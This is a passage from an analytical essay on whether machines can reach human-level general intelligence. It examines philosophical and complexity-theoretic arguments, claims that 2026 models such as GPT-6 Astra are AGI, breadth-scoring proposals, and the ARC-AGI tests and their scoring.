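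In 1972, when much of AI research consisted of writing facts and rules for a computer to follow, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like this. An experienced driver doesn't look up a rule for when to slow down on a wet bend, and anyone who tries to write one soon needs more rules for the exceptions, and then rules for recognising the exceptions.

Learned networks have shown that this objection is largely right about hand-written rules but largely wrong about what machines can do. For example, nobody has managed to write rules that reliably tell a cat from a small dog in photographs, whatever the pose and light. But in 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by adjusting its weights on examples, so its engineers never had to state what a cat looks like.

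A neural network does run on a computer that follows rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about cats. A brain could in the same way be open to simulation cell by cell, even if no list of instructions captures what its owner knows how to do. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed for this, since he accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network. (Dreyfus's emphasis on the body raises a separate question about robots, just as Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can't originate anything is really about imagination.)

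### Systems that resist modelling

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Dreyfus, because their argument covers learned networks as well:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a person in a natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

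"Complex" is a technical term here for a system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is physical, but they deny that anyone could obtain the model needed to emulate it.

Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one moment. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts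 with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because of a few enormous winners, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

A model's error on its training examples is a guide to its later error only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new distributions, so even excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

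That warning about guarantees is fair, but it applies to people too. A nurse who retrains as a bookkeeper has also learned only from the past, and has no guarantee that next year's accounts will resemble this year's. People manage because they keep learning and because new situations have much in common with old ones. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could do the same, which doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone.

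They also reply to the argument from physics. Simulating a brain exactly would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of the environment that constantly affects them. Nobody has this information or a way to measure it. This is a serious objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but Chalmers's argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Brains keep working despite small changes in temperature and the loss of individual cells, which suggests that much of the atomic detail doesn't matter, though nobody yet knows how much of it does.

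Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce just one course of events in a non-ergodic system and would not predict what happens in an open environment. But a person's life is also just one such course of events. A simulated bookkeeper would have human-level intelligence if it could keep the books and learn a new job as well as the person it simulates, even if it couldn't forecast the future.

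Premise 3 also confuses two kinds of model, the precise procedure a computer carries out and a theory of the result. The procedure can be produced without the theory. Evolution built brains without a theory of brains, and engineers train language models without a complete theory of language. Some defenders of machine intelligence cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function. They accept that networks have enough capacity, so their dispute with the defenders is about learning.

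They dismiss high benchmark scores because they consider the benchmarks flawed. One of their examples is an audit OpenAI published in February 2026, which covered 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and some frontier models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers scores. Neither kind of flaw is evidence of what a machine could do in principle.

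### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish what is possible in principle from what is feasible, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". They argue against the claim that machine learning will inevitably lead to AGI, and they give every advantage to Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build it this way.

The data are pairs drawn from a distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation and something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of the situation's string. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows, and the pairs contain no errors or irrelevant details. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

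Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves slightly more like a person than chance would. In symbols, she needs

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If there are 16 possible behaviours and 4 are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to beat 25% by the margin ε(n). The margin can be small and may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method also only has to produce such a program with a similarly modest probability. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

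A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, a tractable method with a running time of n² takes 10,000 steps, while an intractable one with a running time of 2ⁿ takes more than 10³⁰.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a sample of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.

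The rest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, repeat this a manageable number of times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably have found one that clearly beats guessing. If none exists, nothing M produces can do so.
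5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case is true, so M has solved Perfect-vs-Chance tractably.
6. Hirahara showed that this can't happen, so M doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, however impressive it looks. They conclude the same about single abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because assembling the pieces would be intractable.

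### What the proof leaves out

Step 2 is flawed because D changes its meaning there, as *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour does not need to work on those other distributions. The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn every efficiently sampled distribution, which computer scientists have broadly accepted since the 1980s.

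Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics depends on people, so the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the ImageNet photographs, which machines have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs show objects made of parts. A learning method can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, that suits this structure. The network that learned ImageNet had such a bias because its design suited natural images. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges similarly replies that the problems people want to solve are not random picks from all possible problems, and that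 methods which work on one often work on others.

A defender could answer that human behaviour is complicated enough to count as nearly arbitrary, but Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues don't prove this, though a proof would be very interesting. They do require that a computer can sample the distribution efficiently, and the lead author has implied that this matters. But gibberish that no person would produce can also meet this requirement.

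Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, some of which produce outputs that nobody can learn to predict. For instance, a person can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is limited and they often need pen and paper. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier, and if the data leave out the key, the learner has an unnatural problem. A human onlooker without the key couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine's failure to predict it wouldn't show that the machine falls below human level.

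The proof also doesn't establish the lower limit on difficulty that van Rooij and colleagues claim. They make Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her method to cope with distributions that have nothing to do with people. And since she has only samples of behaviour to work from, the result wouldn't apply to someone who emulated a brain from a detailed scan.

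Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-level intelligence. Human behaviour may contain something important that is intractable to learn, or nobody may find the right inductive bias, but the proof gives no reason to believe either.

### Too expensive

Even where a problem really is intractable, the practical consequences can be small. For example, no tractable method is known for finding the shortest route through a large number of towns, yet people and computers routinely find routes that are nearly as short. A machine doesn't need perfect solutions to match people, since people don't find them either. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from computational complexity ignore extra resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward.

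Intractability results of this kind also rest on unproved assumptions. The best known is P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, checking a proposed solution is tractable but finding one is not. Most computer scientists believe it, but according to *Respect the P v NP Problem*, nobody has a viable approach to settling the question.

Guerzhoy uses evolution to challenge the view that human-level language is intractable to produce. If physical processes on Earth produced people who speak, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something fantastically unlikely happened. He would sooner believe that P = NP. It seems easier to doubt that the task was intractable, since evolution had to produce only some creatures that could speak, in one particular world, not solve the hardest problems a mathematician could devise.

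## Whether today's systems already count as generally intelligent

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that current LLMs are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Between them, they cover philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

### The argument from behaviour

Their argument runs roughly like this:

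1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and people are the clear case of having enough.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. It would be biased to demand more of machines than of people.
4. Current LLMs show at least as much breadth and depth as we ask of an individual person.
5. The best explanation is that LLMs have general intelligence too.

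Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for premise 4. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges thought GPT-4.5 was the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The expert tier consists of gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that the best LLMs have reached the expert tier and that few people ever reach the superhuman one.

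Much of their comment is about what general intelligence does not require. They argue that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a brain like ours. Nor does it require a body, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they also say it doesn't require initiative, because the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked, or fast learning, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

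Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, gives a reason to expect such breadth from a system trained on text. He claims that mastering language makes every other task possible. People can describe nearly any task in words, and predicting how a description continues often requires knowledge of the task. To predict the last line of a worked sum, for example, a model has to get the sum right. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) quotes a similar argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and contrasts it with a 2022 essay by Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

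That verdict doesn't apply to current systems, which developers also train by checking whether their answers are correct and their programs work. Agüera y Arcas's claim is also too strong, because reading a perfect description of how to ride a bicycle doesn't enable someone to ride one.

### Does the same evidence mean the same thing?

Most critics attack premises 2 and 3. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin returns to the machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. He argues that it could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist only in behaviour. He adds that using everything we know about a system isn't bias. A shopper can usually tell by eye that a piece of fruit is real, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, it matters whether an answer came from a human brain or from a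 computer that engineers built.

The table does refute the idea that intelligence is nothing but behaviour, but Chen and colleagues only infer intelligence from behaviour. The table fails as a rival explanation of that behaviour because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible hundred-word messages, and no LLM could store replies to more than a tiny fraction of them. Maudlin answers that LLMs prove an unintelligent system needn't be so large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His fruit example is more convincing, but a shopper who suspects that a fruit is fake can cut it open. Similarly, researchers can give LLMs unfamiliar tasks and examine how they reach their answers.

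In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser rejects the definition in premise 1 as circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also calls it too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers only process symbols by their physical form, so they can only imitate intelligence, as stage magicians can only imitate magic.

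The wording is circular, as charged, but this matters little because Chen and colleagues also name the domains they mean, and anyone can recognise a mathematics problem without a theory of cognition. The comparison with magicians fails for many uses of intelligence, because a computer can actually prove a theorem, while a magician only appears to make a coin vanish. Feser could still be right that the computer understands nothing. But he says that improvements could only make the simulation more convincing, so no performance would change his mind, and his objection doesn't settle what machines can do.

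Two contributors to the Daily Nous discussion found more specific gaps. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues first take people as the standard, by asking whether a system can handle nearly every cognitive task that people can, and then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. They could fix this by limiting the claim to non-physical tasks, as *Levels of AGI* does, but the conclusion would then be narrower than it sounds.

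Will Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He finds the Oracle of Delphi a weak counterexample, and he's right that it shows at most that an oracle could be intelligent, not generally intelligent. Still, the agents in the simulated offices of *CoworkerBench* had to work out from an inbox what needed doing, which is about as much goal-forming as many employers ask of a new employee. The chess master is an even weaker example. It shows that slow learners can end up equally skilled, but Chollet defines intelligence as the speed of learning, so anyone who relies on the example is assuming that his definition is wrong.

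Mitchell gives a better reason to treat people and machines differently. Premise 2 works for people because one human skill often predicts others. Someone who wins a mathematical olympiad medal can nearly always do a child's word problem too. She argues that AI systems have "jagged" abilities, excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. Researchers at Apple showed this in 2025 by adding irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is still 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

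Some evidence also supports her worry about memorised test questions. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on one set of programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and far worse on later ones.

So testers can't infer a machine's other abilities from a gold medal, and have to test those abilities separately. This weakens the step from the expert tier to general intelligence, but doesn't disprove the conclusion. Mitchell's examples also concern models that newer ones have overtaken, and the kiwi test needs a human comparison, since irrelevant numbers can mislead pupils too. But the unevenness has persisted. In late 2026, even the best office agent often failed on a workday that it had handled correctly in another attempt.

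The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that the question is poorly posed. Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right for the LLMs of February 2026. They could competently attempt a far wider range of written tasks than any one person, which is a kind of generality, but they also failed where no comparable person would.

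### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

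An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, but that no longer applies. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counted this as his third such declaration. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post didn't mention that test, and no AI system is known to have passed it. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did,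 since OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't make his claim false.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't comparable, since a low score may only mean that the benchmark is hard. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've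 entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation.

Many of the proposed tests are very different from these benchmarks. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. A machine passes the coffee test by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot student test by earning a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test by doing the jobs that people do. Software alone can't pass the coffee test because the test requires a robot. For the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

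The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult could write such a screenplay, so a machine might fail at tasks like this and still be as versatile as nearly everyone.

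People can also credit the wrong system with an achievement. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Solving it would arguably belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier. But according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society notes that having abilities spread over several systems is not the same as having one system with all of them.

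The consultancy Forrester did supply a definition of AGI, published in August 2025, with three criteria. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* credits Astra with building its own tools, because it wrote new software libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games, and with only just teaching itself, because it lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. Collaboration was the weakest of the three. Forrester deserves credit for fixing its criteria in advance, but its lowest stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would be narrow by most other definitions.

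### Measuring breadth

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, gives AI systems a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard account of how human abilities are organised. The theory places general ability, or g, at the top, about ten broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. The researchers adapted human tests to ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The project's website still showed only these two models in August 2026, so there is no comparable figure for Astra.

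An average can hide a gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and its strengths in mathematics and writing made up for this in the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind can't trade abilities in this way, because a severe weakness in one limits what the others can achieve. The proposed remedy is the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

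M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores.

A hypothetical system that scores 50 in all ten domains has the same average, 50, as one that scores 100 in five domains and zero in the rest. At p = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The uneven system's square roots are five 10s and five zeros, which average 5, so it gets 25, while the even system still gets 50. Fourati's final score averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single value of p.

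| Measure (%) | Flat profile | Half full, half empty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50 | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| p = −1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, a point above the original figure.)

The lower scores describe an uneven system better than the average does, but their exact values mean little. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a number a thousand times larger, still well below 1%, would roughly double the result. Fourati also cites GPT-4's score of about 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark as support for the 7%, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily match by chance.

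Fourati's measure is also harsh on some people. A patient with severe amnesia who had full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would average 90% but score less than 40% on this measure. Most people would say that patient still has general intelligence, and if so, a single gap can't be enough to rule it out in a machine. GPT-5 had other weaknesses, however, including scores of 40% for vision and 30% for speed.

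Fourati applied the same method to four models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 17 benchmarks, and again found gaps that didn't show in the averages. Those results can't extend the series from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because the benchmarks don't correspond to the ten domains.

### Do the scores rise and fall together?

Spearman's method checks whether those who do well on one test also do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied it to language models. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and found that all 28 correlations he could reliably compute were positive and averaged 0.82. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. On five benchmarks, a single factor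 explained 90% of the variance among 19 models. For people, the figure is typically 40–60%.

The factor's share fell over time. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, it was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, some in searching deeply for an answer and others in recalling a wide range of facts.

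He warns that the samples are tiny. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variance even if their scores were random, and usually much more. The apparent fall could therefore be due to chance.

Larger samples wouldn't make this a measure of generality, either. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and that alone makes scores rise together. If researchers tested toddlers and adults on vocabulary, jumping and arithmetic, a single factor, age, would explain most of the variance. If the factor explained a smaller share of the variance among models, that wouldn't mean they had become narrower. The share can fall even when two models both improve on every benchmark, if one improves mostly in mathematics and the other mostly in general knowledge. The four benchmarks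 are also all written tests, so the study doesn't show how the same models would do at anything else.

### What experts think and expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026, and the question was about methods, so someone could agree with the 76% and still think, as Chen and colleagues do, that LLMs meet a modest definition of general intelligence.

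Specialists who commented on Astra were mostly sceptical. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He may well be right, but an eight-year-old also fails at most of what Astra can do, so this would be more evidence that Astra's abilities are uneven. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that Astra is not AGI.

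Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", using the versatility of a well-educated adult as his standard. When he asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He also helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Halperin himself expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

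He thinks real (after-inflation) interest rates are the best sign of what investors expect. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10%, real rates would be near 10%. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. These figures reflect expected growth, which depends on much more than a model's versatility. A generally intelligent system would hardly change interest rates if it were too expensive or too unreliable for most firms to use.

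## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC tests

Most scores quoted for and against AGI measure what a system can already do, not how well it adapts. Adaptation is the ability to learn an unfamiliar task while facing it, and a system that needs less experience adapts better. Exams can't isolate this ability. In an accountancy exam, a candidate who reasons from a few principles could get the same mark as one who has worked through ten years of past papers, and language models have read far more past papers than either.

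The best-known tests of adaptation come from Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He released the first test in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The foundation develops new versions and runs competitions on them.

### Puzzles with a few examples

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzle below is invented but has the same form. Digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

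| Example 1 | becomes | Example 2 | becomes | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 0 0 0 | 2 2 2 2 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 6 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 4 0 5 0 | 4 4 5 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 3 | 3 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 5 |

Every colour except 5 spreads along its row until it reaches the edge or a 5. So in the new grid, the top row should become 0 5 6 6, the middle row should stay empty, and the bottom row should become 7 7 7 5.

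Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles doesn't help. Language models made little progress for years, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a summary by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

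ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average person solved at most 53% of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 and a refined version of Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company's new model had scored 98.5% on the first version of the test and 95.0% on the second.

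The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from preparation. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours ARC assigns to those digits, but the prompt did not name the test or give the colours. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the test puzzles.

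Human reasoning also depends partly on familiarity with the subject. Most people fail a well-known logic puzzle about letters and numbers on cards, but solve the same puzzle when it is about under-age drinking. The technical report therefore overstates the difference between these models, which reason well only where they have enough knowledge, and people, whose reasoning it describes as "not bound by domain knowledge".

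### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 hand-made games. ARC Prize has put 25 of them on its website for anyone to play, uses another 55 to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. ARC Prize tells each model in the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win.

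The foundation wants to test four abilities. The player has to explore, because the game reveals information only in response to actions. It has to model the game by turning what it sees into rules that predict what will happen next. It has to set a goal, since nobody explains what counts as winning. It also has to plan a route to that goal and correct the plan when something unexpected happens.

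In the public game cd82, for example, the top left of the screen shows a target pattern. One key turns a bucket, and another dips it in paint. A newcomer has to find out what the keys do, realise that the direction the bucket faces matters, and guess that the aim is to reproduce the target.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

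### The human comparison

To compare machines with people, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In 90-minute sessions, they had one attempt at each game and received $5 for every game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that every game met this standard.

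A typical person does much worse than that. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts in total, or 42%. All ten players who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of 14 completed one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

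The selection of games also favours people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that too few people could complete, so a game that only a machine could solve would not have been included.

### Counting actions

The score measures how many actions a system takes as well as how far it gets. For each level that it completes,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

- a is the number of actions the AI took.
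- h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level.

If h is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the score of a system that tries everything until something works. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning does not lower the score.

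With an even number of players, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the slower of the middle two, so the baseline is third place out of either four or five. The foundation originally used the second-best player and capped each level at 100%, but found that one lucky run could distort the baseline. The cap is now 115%, which lets a very efficient level partly make up for a poor one. (The formula printed in the technical report puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the text there also gives 115% as the maximum.)

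A game's score is an average weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Two of the 11 people who tried cd82 completed only the first two of its six levels, so each could score at most (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 3/21, or 14%, however few actions they took.

The baseline excludes everyone who gave up before finishing a level, so on hard levels it is the median of the better players. But machines benefit because reasoning doesn't count toward the score. They can consider each move for as long as somebody pays for the computing, while the human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game.

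### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common kinds of failure in 160 recordings of these two models.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, by its fourth action Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand and physics, and another game as Breakout. A model could also complete a level without understanding how. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking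 teleported its character. It kept clicking in the second level, which required it to match and push shapes.

These recordings suggest that the low scores reflected real failures to learn, but the format in which the models received the games probably also contributed. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. When the model received the level as a grid of numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. When it received a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed six, compared with about ten for people. This was a single trial on an easy level, but a person given 4,096 numbers instead of a screen would probably struggle too.

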